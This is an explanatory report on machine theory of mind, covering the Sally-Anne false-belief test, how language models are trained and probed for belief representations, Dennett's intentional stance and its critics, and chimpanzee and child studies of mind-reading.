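# Machine theory of mind: whether learned models can model beliefs and desires without having them

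## Modelling a mind, having one and sharing its states

Theory of mind is the ability to predict or explain what others do by representing their beliefs, desires and intentions. People use it constantly, mostly without noticing. In *Theory of Mind*, the psychologist Henry Wellman (2024) gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. Machine theory of mind is the same ability in a computer system. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) used the phrase for a neural network trained to predict how simple artificial agents would move around a grid. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also answer questions about what characters in a story think and want.

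The onlooker in Wellman's example has beliefs and desires of her own. It is much less clear whether a computer system has any, which raises the question of whether it needs them to keep track of someone else's. In this report, the observer is the system or person that does the predicting, and the target is the agent whose behaviour or states the observer models. The target may be a person, an animal, a program or a character in a story.

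### Belief and desire

A belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk, both examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Believing something in this sense doesn't require conscious reflection, and it doesn't imply religious faith or uncertainty.

Desire is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge for one until she gets it, find the thought of tea pleasant and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about.

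A belief and a desire can have the same content, as when one person believes that it will rain and another wants it to rain. They differ in what philosophers call direction of fit, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains through truth and satisfaction. A belief is true if the world is as the person believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. Someone who finds that the world does not match a belief should change the belief, whereas a mismatch with a desire gives them a reason to change the world.

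An action is explained by a belief and a desire together. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. If she disliked beer or thought the fridge was empty, she would not have that reason to go. Many pairs of beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour, which makes it hard for an observer to infer the right one. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect a dry day, or he may expect rain and enjoy getting wet.

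### The Sally-Anne story

*"Theory of Mind" as a Mechanism of Selective Attention* (Leslie, 2000) describes a short story that psychologists use to test for theory of mind. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and goes away. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person being tested is then asked where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

Sally will look in the basket. To predict this, the observer has to take into account that she wants the marble and believes it is in the basket, although Anne has moved it to the box. Experimenters who act out the story for children also ask where Sally first put the marble and where it is now, to check that the child has followed and remembered the events. Children usually start predicting correctly soon after their fourth birthday. Younger children tend to say that Sally will look in the box, where the marble really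 is.

This is the standard false-belief test, and it works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble was, without considering what Sally thinks. Once Anne has moved it, the marble's actual location and the place where Sally thinks it is lead to different predictions. But an observer could still get the right answer from the regularity that people look for things where they last put them, which makes no reference to beliefs. A regularity like this, linking situations to actions, is a behaviour rule, and much of the argument over animals, infants and machines is about whether a given success needed anything more.

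### Three ways to stand to someone else's state

An observer can model a target's state, have a state of the same kind, and be put into that state by the target. Everyday talk of "understanding" or "sharing" a point of view doesn't distinguish between these three.

To model a state is to represent the target as being in it. In Leslie's theory of how children do this, the representation specifies an agent, an attitude, a thing in the world that the attitude concerns, and the content of the attitude. A two-year-old who watches her mother talk into a banana represents that her mother is pretending, of the banana, that it is a telephone. The child does not take the banana for a telephone, because "it is a telephone" occurs only inside a description of what her mother is doing. The same format can represent a false belief, such as Sally's belief, of the marble, that it is in the basket. Modelling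 in this sense does not require copying the target's inner workings. As Rabinowitz and colleagues point out, people model one another without estimating the activity of one another's neurons.

Having the same kind of state as the target does not require thinking about the target. Two strangers who both believe that the shop shuts at six have the same belief, even if neither knows the other exists.

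The target puts the observer into a state only if the target's own state causes the observer's. The clearest examples are emotions. People in a panicking crowd start to panic, and newborn babies cry when they hear other babies cry. Psychologists call this emotional contagion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* stresses that the person affected need not realise where the feeling came from. A baby can therefore catch distress from another baby without modelling anyone's distress.

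On a strict definition, empathy combines all of this. De Vignemont and Singer (2006), in *The empathic brain*, require that a person be in an emotional state, that the state match someone else's, that observing or imagining the other's state caused it, and that the person know the other is its source. Without the emotional state, the person is only taking the other's perspective, as when I infer from your behaviour that you are anxious but feel no anxiety myself, and without knowledge of the source, the shared state is contagion. They also describe an observer who has never had vertigo and meets someone terrified by a drop. They suggest that this observer has no such feeling to draw on and may have to rely on perspective-taking.

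One experiment they review suggests that a person can recognise another's pain without sharing it. Volunteers played a money game with two partners, one fair and one unfair, and then lay in a brain scanner while the partners received painful stimulation. When the fair partner was in pain, both men and women showed activity in two regions that also respond to one's own pain. The men showed no such response to the unfair partner. Instead, they showed more activity in areas associated with reward, and the increase correlated with how much they said they wanted revenge. The men almost certainly knew that the unfair partner was in pain, since the pain seems to have gratified them. The evidence for sharing is indirect, because overlapping brain activity is only a sign of a shared feeling, and pain is also a very different state from belief.

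The same analysis applies to Sally's belief. A child who saw Anne move the marble models Sally's belief that it is in the basket without sharing it. A second child, who comes in late, sees Sally walk to the basket and concludes that the marble must be inside, has acquired the false belief from her. Both children will predict that Sally looks in the basket, so we cannot tell from that prediction alone whether a child shares her mistake. We can tell by asking where the marble is now, because the first child will point to the box and the second to the basket.

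The first child does not share Sally's belief about the marble, but seems to have formed a true belief that it is in the box. The story is therefore a clear example of an observer who models a belief without sharing it, but not of an observer who has no beliefs.

Desires come closer than beliefs to being states an observer can model without having. Someone who dislikes chocolate, or is indifferent to it, can predict that a friend will pick the chocolate cake by modelling the friend's desire. (The friend's obvious pleasure may make the observer want a slice, but the prediction did not depend on that.) Very young children seem able to do this too. In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) had an experimenter taste two foods in front of infants, showing disgust at one and happiness at the other, and then ask for food. Infants of 18 months handed over the food she had liked,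 even when they preferred the other. These infants no doubt wanted something, such as to give her what she had asked for. But an observer needs no taste in cakes to predict which one the friend will choose, whereas predicting where Sally will look seems to require some view of where the marble is.

Imagining a mental state is a way of modelling it that resembles having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Frank, who stands outside a café, wants a beer, believes that he can buy one there and decides to go in. Another person can imagine having the same desire and belief, apply her own decision-making processes to them, and reach an imagined decision to go in. Her imagined states resemble Frank's in content and lead to similar conclusions, but they do not guide action in the usual way, so she does not walk into the café.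 According to simulation theory, people usually predict each other like this. If so, they model other minds using processes that they have because they have beliefs and desires themselves, which leaves open whether an observer could model minds using different processes.

### Two readings of "without having them"

The question of whether a model can track beliefs and desires without having them is really two questions.

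On the narrow reading, the question is whether an observer can model a particular belief or desire without sharing it. It plainly can. Any child who knows where the marble is and passes the Sally-Anne test does so, as does anyone who buys a present they would hate to receive. This poses no special difficulty for machines. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave their network a view of the whole grid, while some of the agents it had to predict could see only part of it. The network therefore often had information that its target lacked, and it had to allow for this to predict well. They also distinguish their task from imitation, because the network had to predict what an agent would do but did not need to be able to do it.

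On the broad reading, the question is whether something with no beliefs or desires at all could model those of others. There is no agreement on this, chiefly because philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. On some theories, having beliefs means behaving in the right patterns, so a system that predicts and answers well enough may qualify by its behaviour alone. Other theories require an inner representation that plays the right role, so one has to examine the system's internals. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers in the older literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only if they defined belief very largely by dispositions, or else in a derivative sense. Language models may have representations complex enough to qualify under more theories.

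Desire raises a parallel problem. The crudest version of the action theory equates desiring a result with being disposed to bring it about. A network that has learned to predict well is disposed to produce good predictions, so on this version it would desire them. Critics object that this version also implies that a woman who stutters desires to stutter. So the broad question may have different answers for belief and desire, and a system could turn out to have beliefs without desires.

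### How networks learn, and how researchers look inside them

A neural network is a long calculation made up of many small, similar steps. Text, images or other inputs go in as lists of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result goes to further units, usually arranged in layers, and the last layer produces the output. The numbers the units compute along the way are called activations. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

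Training sets the weights. At the start they are random and the output is useless. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. It then calculates, for each weight w, how a small change in that weight would affect the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

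Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over a very large number of examples. Nobody writes rules for the task, and we can't tell what method the network has learned just by looking at the weights.

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It produces longer text by choosing one of these, adding it to the end and repeating the process. Suppose a training text tells Sally's story and continues "Sally looks for her marble in the basket". When the model predicts the last word, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, "basket". A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about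 2.3. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which makes "basket" more probable. Developers then usually train the model further, on sample conversations and on rewards for good answers, to turn it into an assistant.

People often write about characters who are mistaken, jealous or hopeful, and a model that tracks what each character knows will predict such text better. A model might also predict it well by using rules about behaviour or similar stories it has memorised. The output does not show which method the model used, so researchers examine its activations.

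A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. To look for Sally's belief, a researcher could write several hundred pairs of stories. In one version Sally is away when Anne moves the marble, and in the other she watches. The researcher runs the language model on every story, records the activations at some layer and trains the probe to tell from these activations alone where Sally thinks the marble is. If the probe also succeeds on new stories with different names, objects and wording, the activations carry that information or something that closely tracks it. The language model may still not use it, because activations hold plenty of information that has no effect on the answer.

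An intervention tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher changes some activations while the model is processing a story and checks whether the output changes. For instance, a model given the version in which Sally watches the move should predict that she will look in the box. The researcher replaces selected activations with those recorded when Sally was away. If the model now predicts that she will look in the basket, those activations helped to determine its prediction. If it also still places the marble in the box, the change affected the belief attributed to Sally but not the model's information about the marble.

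Such a result would be good evidence of modelling without sharing, which is the narrow reading. For the broad reading, the activations that encode the marble's real location are more interesting, because they are the obvious candidates for a belief of the model's own. But a language model has only a text about an invented marble, so the most it could believe, like any human reader, is that in the story the marble is in the box. A child who watches the scene acted out with props, by contrast, has a belief about an actual marble.

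## Dennett's intentional stance and its critics, from 1971

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we find out whether something has beliefs by seeing how well we can predict its behaviour if we treat it as a believer. In his view, its inner workings matter only because they have to produce that behaviour. He rejected the assumption that a belief is a state inside the system, which researchers make when they look for a model's own beliefs among its activations.

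### Predicting a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. In principle, the player could take the physical stance, using the machine's actual state and the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits until a reply comes out. Nobody could do this calculation for a computer, but people do take the physical stance towards simpler things, such as a branch that will break under snow, and towards breakdowns, such as a computer that won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

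Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that each part works as designed. A player who knew the program could work out the reply by following its instructions. Most of us predict alarm clocks this way, without knowing whether they run on springs or batteries.

By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent's best hope of predicting a move was to ask which one would be most rational, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the computer had. This is the intentional stance, where "intentional" means "about something", as beliefs and desires are, rather than "deliberate". The stance assumes that the machine is well designed and works as its designers meant it to, so its predictions fail when the program plays badly. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can predict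 and explain from this stance.

Dennett argued that rules linking stimuli to bodily movements could not replace the intentional stance. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If we move the bar an inch further away, everyone expects the mouse to take a fifth step, but a rule about movements implies that it will jab its nose into empty air. A rule about results also fails. Suppose a man has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures, and then sees the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. He will press the button under the line that looks longer. A rule that he picks the longer one does not predict this, so we have to consider what he believes.

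In Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), the predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and finally predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. As a rule of thumb, the predictor credits it with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has put it in a position to learn. For people, the basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.

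These steps give the right answer about Sally, because we credit her with what she saw before she left but not with what Anne did afterwards. Dennett thought that every false belief needs a special history of this sort, which consists mainly of true beliefs.

### What makes something a believer

In 1971 Dennett set aside whether the chess computer really has beliefs. His definition required only that ascribing beliefs to it help predict its behaviour, and he was happy for readers to call them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" instead. Ten years later he took the much stronger view that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity by ascribing beliefs to it is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. This is interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can predict and explain well by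 ascribing them.

An obvious worry is that everything would then have beliefs. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we would predict that it stays put, and it does. He answered that ascribing these beliefs and desires to the lectern gives us no predictive power, because we already knew it would do nothing and chose them to fit.

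In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that a thermostat has three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). He considered such an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but of little use, since engineers understand thermostats well without doing so.

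Ascribing mental states is more useful with complicated machines. McCarthy describes a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users, refusing to run someone's program. The user might guess that the system believes he has just had a turn or has used up his quota. An engineer can test such guesses without knowing much about the code. Even with the whole program, an engineer often can't observe its state at a given moment, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly.

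McCarthy proposed standards to keep the ascription of beliefs from being arbitrary. They apply to a function B(s, p), which is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. The machine need not store any sentences. The beliefs that a good B ascribes include some of their own obvious consequences, change sensibly as information comes in and are mostly consistent. They also make the machine's behaviour look fairly rational given its goals. A good B ascribes no more beliefs than it needs to meet these standards, so it ascribes none to a stone. McCarthy compared finding B to solving a cryptogram, where a long enough text almost never has two different solutions.

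Dennett used the thermostat to explain how a state comes to be about one thing rather than another. With different attachments, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. Dennett then imagined giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, and so gives more reason to say that it has beliefs about the temperature. Dennett saw no "magic moment" at which a mere mechanism becomes a believer.

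On Dennett's account, a system can have beliefs without having a separate inner state for each one. He distinguished two claims. The first, which he thought was beyond serious doubt, is that people's behaviour has a pattern that we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. The second, which philosophers call the language of thought hypothesis, is that the brain has a matching pattern, with a distinct state for each belief and parts of that state corresponding to the words we would use to express it. Dennett expected some version of the second claim to prove true, but he regarded it as a guess about how brains work and thought people would still have beliefs if it were false.

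### Real patterns and useful fictions

If believers are whatever we find it useful to treat as believers, then belief seems to depend on the observer's limits. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this point with an example that Dennett took up. Suppose Martians were so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They would not need the intentional stance, so perhaps from their point of view we would not be believers.

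Dennett replied that these Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, the Martians can predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he or countless other people could have placed the order with countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see what those possible orders have in common has missed a fact about the world.

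Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, confirming that her husband is coming home early with his boss and asking him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after calculating, among much else, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

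*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gave a more exact account of what the Martians miss. It considers a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, with blocks of ten black dots alternating with blocks of ten white ones, plus some random printing errors. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the errors are few, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. With enough errors, the list of exceptions becomes so long that the rule no longer shortens the description, and the pattern is no longer there.

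The same holds for a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer and therefore play chess. Predicting its next move from the rule alone would mean following a few trillion cells through several hundred thousand steps. Someone who recognises the arrangement as a chess player can predict the move by looking for a good one. That prediction may be wrong, but it takes a tiny fraction of the work.

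These examples were meant to rule out reading beliefs as merely useful fictions, a reading Dennett himself had encouraged. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) quotes earlier passages in which Dennett called beliefs "idealized fictions" for predicting and explaining action. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compared them to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is an abstract point, and so is what he called his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Physicists take only the first seriously, because it helps them describe real forces. Beliefs likewise help us describe something real, and people can win bets on what others will do by ascribing beliefs to them, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on astrology.

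Dennett also insisted that beliefs have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because it leads more people in New York to believe that lunch is free. Changing the sign's meaning affects the crowd more than changing its colour does.

Dennett accepted a drawback of this mild realism. Two people might interpret the same woman differently, predict her equally well for many years, and yet disagree about a momentous decision. He held that there might then be no further fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far this account is committed to realism and proposes a stricter test, under which a system really has the pattern only if a short program can compute the system's interpretation.

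### When the observer is a machine

The Martian in the contest makes predictions, places a bet and wants to win. Dennett pointed out that the Martian must therefore regard himself as an intentional system, even if he does not see humans that way. Others can predict an observer too, and the same standard applies to it.

Suppose a program watches the Sally-Anne story and answers questions about it. We might predict its answers by assuming that it believes the marble is in the box, believes that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and wants to answer correctly. If this works over a wide range of questions, and nothing simpler works nearly as well, then on Dennett's view the program has those beliefs and that desire. It has them because we can predict its own behavior this way, not because it models Sally's beliefs. Philosophers now apply the same reasoning to language models.

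A narrower program might output only the probability that Sally goes to the basket. If a short rule predicted that output as well as the intentional stance did, there would be little reason to ascribe beliefs to the program, even if it always predicted Sally's behaviour correctly. The network that Rabinowitz and colleagues built, partly under Dennett's influence, had a similarly narrow job. Under interpretationism, then, an observer can model beliefs while having none, but only if its own behaviour is fairly simple. An observer that also used its model of Sally to teach her, trick her or help her find the marble would be much harder to predict without the intentional stance.

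Dennett also held that we have to ascribe beliefs and desires jointly, because the same behaviour fits many pairs of them. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may want to stay dry and expect no rain, or he may expect rain and not mind getting wet. If Dennett is right, a machine could not have beliefs without desires, since we could not then infer its beliefs from its behaviour.

### Mistakes and irrationality

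The intentional stance assumes that its target is rational, and people often aren't. Stich gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands back two cents too little. We assume that he is bad at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. In another example, an astronaut can see an asteroid through the window but forgets to allow for its gravity when he sets the controls. We explain such mistakes by citing what people believe and where they went wrong, but a perfectly rational system would never make them. Stich feared that Dennett's notion of belief would leave us unable to describe ordinary mistakes, and would make nonsense of psychologists' experiments on them.

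One defence is that evolution might be expected to produce creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich replied that natural selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive, whether or not they are true. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything similar may form many false beliefs about food and live longer as a result.

Dennett's better defence was to treat perfect rationality as a starting point, to be revised downwards as we learn about a particular target or about common human failings. Stich preferred this version, and it does deal with the lemonade stand. But the more corrections we add, the more our predictions rely on knowledge of how the target works, which brings us closer to the design stance. Stich also doubted that there is a clear ideal to start from. He asked whether a frog, when a fly passes, ought to believe that there is an insect to its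 right, that there is food there, or only that flicking out its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth.

Stich proposed that we ascribe beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves rather than with an ideally rational agent. To say that someone believes it is raining is to say that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It is raining" sincerely. Familiar mistakes cause no difficulty for this account, because we make them too. If people do ascribe beliefs this way, they need beliefs of their own as the standard of comparison, and a machine without any would have to ascribe beliefs some other way.

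### Thermostats and simple rules

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepted most of Dennett's approach but did not want it to cover thermostats. He proposed a "unity condition" that lets us explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if the explanation brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common.

He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That one rule covers everything it does to feed, so saying that it wants food adds nothing to the explanation. He contrasts this with an animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these episodes, but each time the animal does something likely to bring it food, or something that would have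 brought it food in the situation it seemed to be in. The second condition allows for errors, as when a frog snaps at a piece of bark. For this animal, belief and desire help explain the behaviour.

Bennett applied the same test to an animal that might itself be modelling minds. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want the others to believe that a leopard is near, or may just want them to climb a tree. If the call always sends them up a tree, we have no reason to credit the monkey with any concern for what they believe. We would need calls made in varied situations, where the listeners could use the information in different ways and their responses had only one thing in common, that they were appropriate if a leopard was near. This condition is just as useful for judging whether a machine represents beliefs or merely predicts movements.

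As Bennett observed, Dennett often seemed to rely on something like the unity condition, for instance when he wrote that finding a much too simple mechanical explanation counts against an intentional one. But he never made it a formal requirement, and in *True Believers* he treated the difference between a thermostat and a person as a matter of degree. Bennett agreed that there are degrees but thought that some things have no beliefs or desires at all.

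McCarthy had offered a different defence, that the three beliefs are what thermostats have in common, though they measure temperature by many different mechanisms. But Bennett has the better argument on this point, because we can describe what they share equally well from the design stance. We can say what all alarm clocks do, whether they run on springs or batteries, without supposing that they believe anything.

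### The same behaviour from different insides

Other critics thought no pattern of behaviour could be enough. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently. He imagined a machine that stores every possible one-hour conversation in which one of the speakers comes across as a sensible person. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would seem intelligent for an hour, but it only looks up replies. It would also pass any false-belief test that fitted into the hour, without working out what Sally thinks.

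No one could build Block's machine. If the human speaker makes 20 remarks, each chosen from only 1,000 possibilities, the table must cover 10⁶⁰ sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett made a similar point about brains, though without mentioning Block. He argued that the demands on a system grow so explosively with the range of its behaviour that a brain must represent things compactly and flexibly. Flexible behaviour is therefore good evidence against a lookup table, but this doesn't refute Block, whose argument requires only that the machine could exist in principle. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The machine's behaviour would differ from a person's in at least one way, since it has no replies stored beyond the hour. But a table that lasted a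 lifetime would remove that difference, and it would be a believer by the definition in *True Believers*.

Stich found a related difficulty in Dennett's concession that we might be shocked to discover that some "people" were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians, and that this could overturn our view of them as believers. The puppets would be just as predictable after the discovery as before, so if we would then stop regarding them as believers, predictability can't be all that matters to us. A defender might reasonably answer that the believer is the puppet and its Martian controller together, but this answer requires us to look at where the behaviour comes from.

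The philosopher John Searle objected that such systems have only "as-if" intentionality, meaning that they behave as if they had beliefs without having any. Futility Closet's *hot air 2* (2024) quotes his account of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and being told about the three beliefs. In Searle's best-known example, the Chinese room, an English speaker follows written instructions to produce answers in Chinese. People outside find the answers convincing, but the English speaker doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position because it manipulates symbols by their form, whereas thoughts have content.

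Dennett's improved thermostat is one reply to Searle. Its states acquire content gradually as it gains connections to the world, and Dennett thought that ours differ only in having vastly more connections. He also denied that people have the built-in content that Searle said machines lack. As Bennett quotes him, human intentionality is itself "derivative", because it comes from what natural selection designed us to do. Bennett agreed that an animal's beliefs depend on how it relates to its surroundings but saw no need to invoke evolution, since people ascribed beliefs to one another for centuries before the theory existed. The thermostat reply is more persuasive for a robot that can see and act than for a system that only exchanges text, because the text system has little more contact with what its symbols are about than the man in the room.

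### Agent or device

If belief is a matter of which description predicts best, it should be possible to compare descriptions numerically. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, did this for the physical and intentional stances. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description specifies a function that the system tries to maximise and derives its actions from that. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a system is an agent, based only on what it does:

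odds after observing = odds before × P(actions | agent) ÷ P(actions | device)

Calculating how probable the actions are if an agent produced them requires knowing which goals are plausible and how reliably agents pursue them. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Orseau and colleagues used a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to goals that a short program can specify. They also assumed "ε-greedy" behaviour, in which the agent acts at random a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the best action.

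Suppose an object in a grid chooses between two directions 20 times, and every time takes the one that leads towards a certain square. With ε = 0.2, an agent seeking that square would choose the better direction with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. A device that moves at random would choose it with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio for all 20 moves is (0.9 ÷ 0.5)²⁰, or about 127,000. Even if we had started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against agency, we should now accept odds of about 127 to 1 in favour, a probability of just over 99%.

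The calculation is closely related to the test in *Real Patterns*. An outcome of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record, so the moves take 20 bits under the device description and about 3 under the agent description. The initial odds against agency add about 10 bits to the agent description, which is still shorter, at about 13 bits to 20.

The result depends on how well the rival description predicts the moves. If a simple device rule gave each move a probability of 0.85, the ratio would be only about 3, and the odds would remain over 300 to 1 against agency. Bennett's unity condition would lead us to expect much the same. Both descriptions predict with certainty that the lectern will stay where it is, so the ratio is 1 and watching the lectern does not change the odds.

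Orseau and colleagues illustrated their method with an object moving around a toy grid, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they tested it only in such small worlds. The result is a subjective probability, which depends on the prior and on the devices one considers. Because the method uses only behaviour, it could not distinguish Block's table from a person who gave the same answers, except through the prior. Another approach, which *Measuring Goal-Directedness* attributes to Biehl and Virgo, defines agency by whether we can interpret a system's internal state as beliefs about the parts of its world that it can't observe.

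## How animals and people predict one another, from 1978

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from research on a chimpanzee. Krupenye and Call (2020) credit it to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees work out what others want and know, as people do. Premack and Woodruff called this ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and anyone who infers them can use them to make predictions.

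### Sarah and the videotapes

Sarah was a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had lived in the laboratory since infancy and had watched a lot of television. Premack and Woodruff showed her four videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get some bananas. In one tape the bananas hung from the ceiling, and in another they lay outside the bars. The trainer stopped each tape before the man succeeded, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room to avoid influencing her. Only one photograph showed the man solving that problem, for instance by stepping onto a box. Sarah chose it in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the same problem, in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box before moving it, perhaps because a chimpanzee is strong enough to move the loaded box and would not see the need to unload it.

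She also did well on problems that didn't involve food. When an actor shivered beside a heater that had gone out, she chose a picture of a burning paper wick over pictures of unlit and burnt-out ones.

Premack and Woodruff's explanation was that Sarah attributed two states to the man, a desire for the bananas and knowledge of how to reach them. They also considered a rival explanation, empathy, in which Sarah imagined herself in his place and picked what she would do there. If that was right, her choices should not depend on who the man was. The man in the tapes was Keith, Sarah's favourite trainer, so to test this they filmed the banana problems again with a man they called Bill, whom she did not seem to like. Sarah watched both sets of tapes, and this time she chose between a photograph of a good outcome and one of a bad outcome, such as the man falling over the box. She chose the good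 outcome all eight times for Keith but only two times out of eight for Bill.

Premack and Woodruff took this as evidence against empathy, but they also thought Sarah might have been choosing what she would like to happen to each man. In that case, her choices would show her preferences, not her predictions. A better test compared a woman with a four-year-old girl on six tasks, to find out whether Sarah expected the child to know less. Sarah chose the correct solution five times out of six for each of them. Children of about that age can do all six tasks, so the result didn't show whether she took the child's knowledge into account.

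The philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman published commentaries on the study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), they independently raised the same difficulty. An observer in the same state as the target can predict correctly by reasoning from its own state, without attributing anything to anyone. As The Open University explains in its teaching material, Sarah may have solved the man's problem herself and picked the photograph of the solution.

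To show that an observer is modelling a target's belief rather than relying on its own, a test needs a case in which the two differ. Beliefs suit such a test because, unlike knowledge, they can be false. Dennett proposed letting chimpanzees watch an experimenter use a key to open a locker full of bananas and then leave the key in box A. While the experimenter is away, someone called Sneaky Pete moves the key to box B. A chimpanzee that expects the experimenter to go to box A cannot be relying on its own belief about where the key is. The false-belief test therefore tests whether an observer can model a belief it does not share, which is the narrow reading of "without having them".

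Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, similarly suggested that Sarah should see a key turned while the actor is looking away. He also thought the empathy explanation was incoherent as Premack and Woodruff had stated it, because it credited Sarah with a view of what the man wanted but not of what he thought. Like Dennett, he held that we can only ascribe beliefs and desires together, and he thought this must also be true of a chimpanzee interpreting a man. Nobody knew what Sarah took her task to be, so Bennett preferred situations in which a chimpanzee could get what it wanted only by anticipating what a cooperative partner was about to do, because its motives would then be clear.

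Bennett also asked why Sarah could not have predicted what the man would do from his behaviour alone. He answered that we should credit her with beliefs about beliefs if predicting him from behaviour alone would be extremely complex and predicting him from his mental states would be fairly simple. He was not sure that her success with the videotapes met this standard.

### Asking children

Developmental psychologists had an easier time because they could ask their subjects questions. In *Beliefs about beliefs*, Wimmer and Perner (1983) told children aged three to nine two stories in which someone puts an object in one place and it ends up in another while he is away, then asked where he would look for it when he came back. None of the three-year-olds correctly pointed to the original place in both stories, but 57% of those aged four to six did, and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting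 explains few of the mistakes, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original place only about a fifth of the time.

Later in the stories, the character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. Because he was wrong about the location, he would accidentally misdirect the friend, and his lie would send the rival to the right place. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search also got this right 85% of the time, whatever their age. They could therefore combine the same false belief with different intentions to predict different actions, and a rule about where people look for things would not be enough for that.

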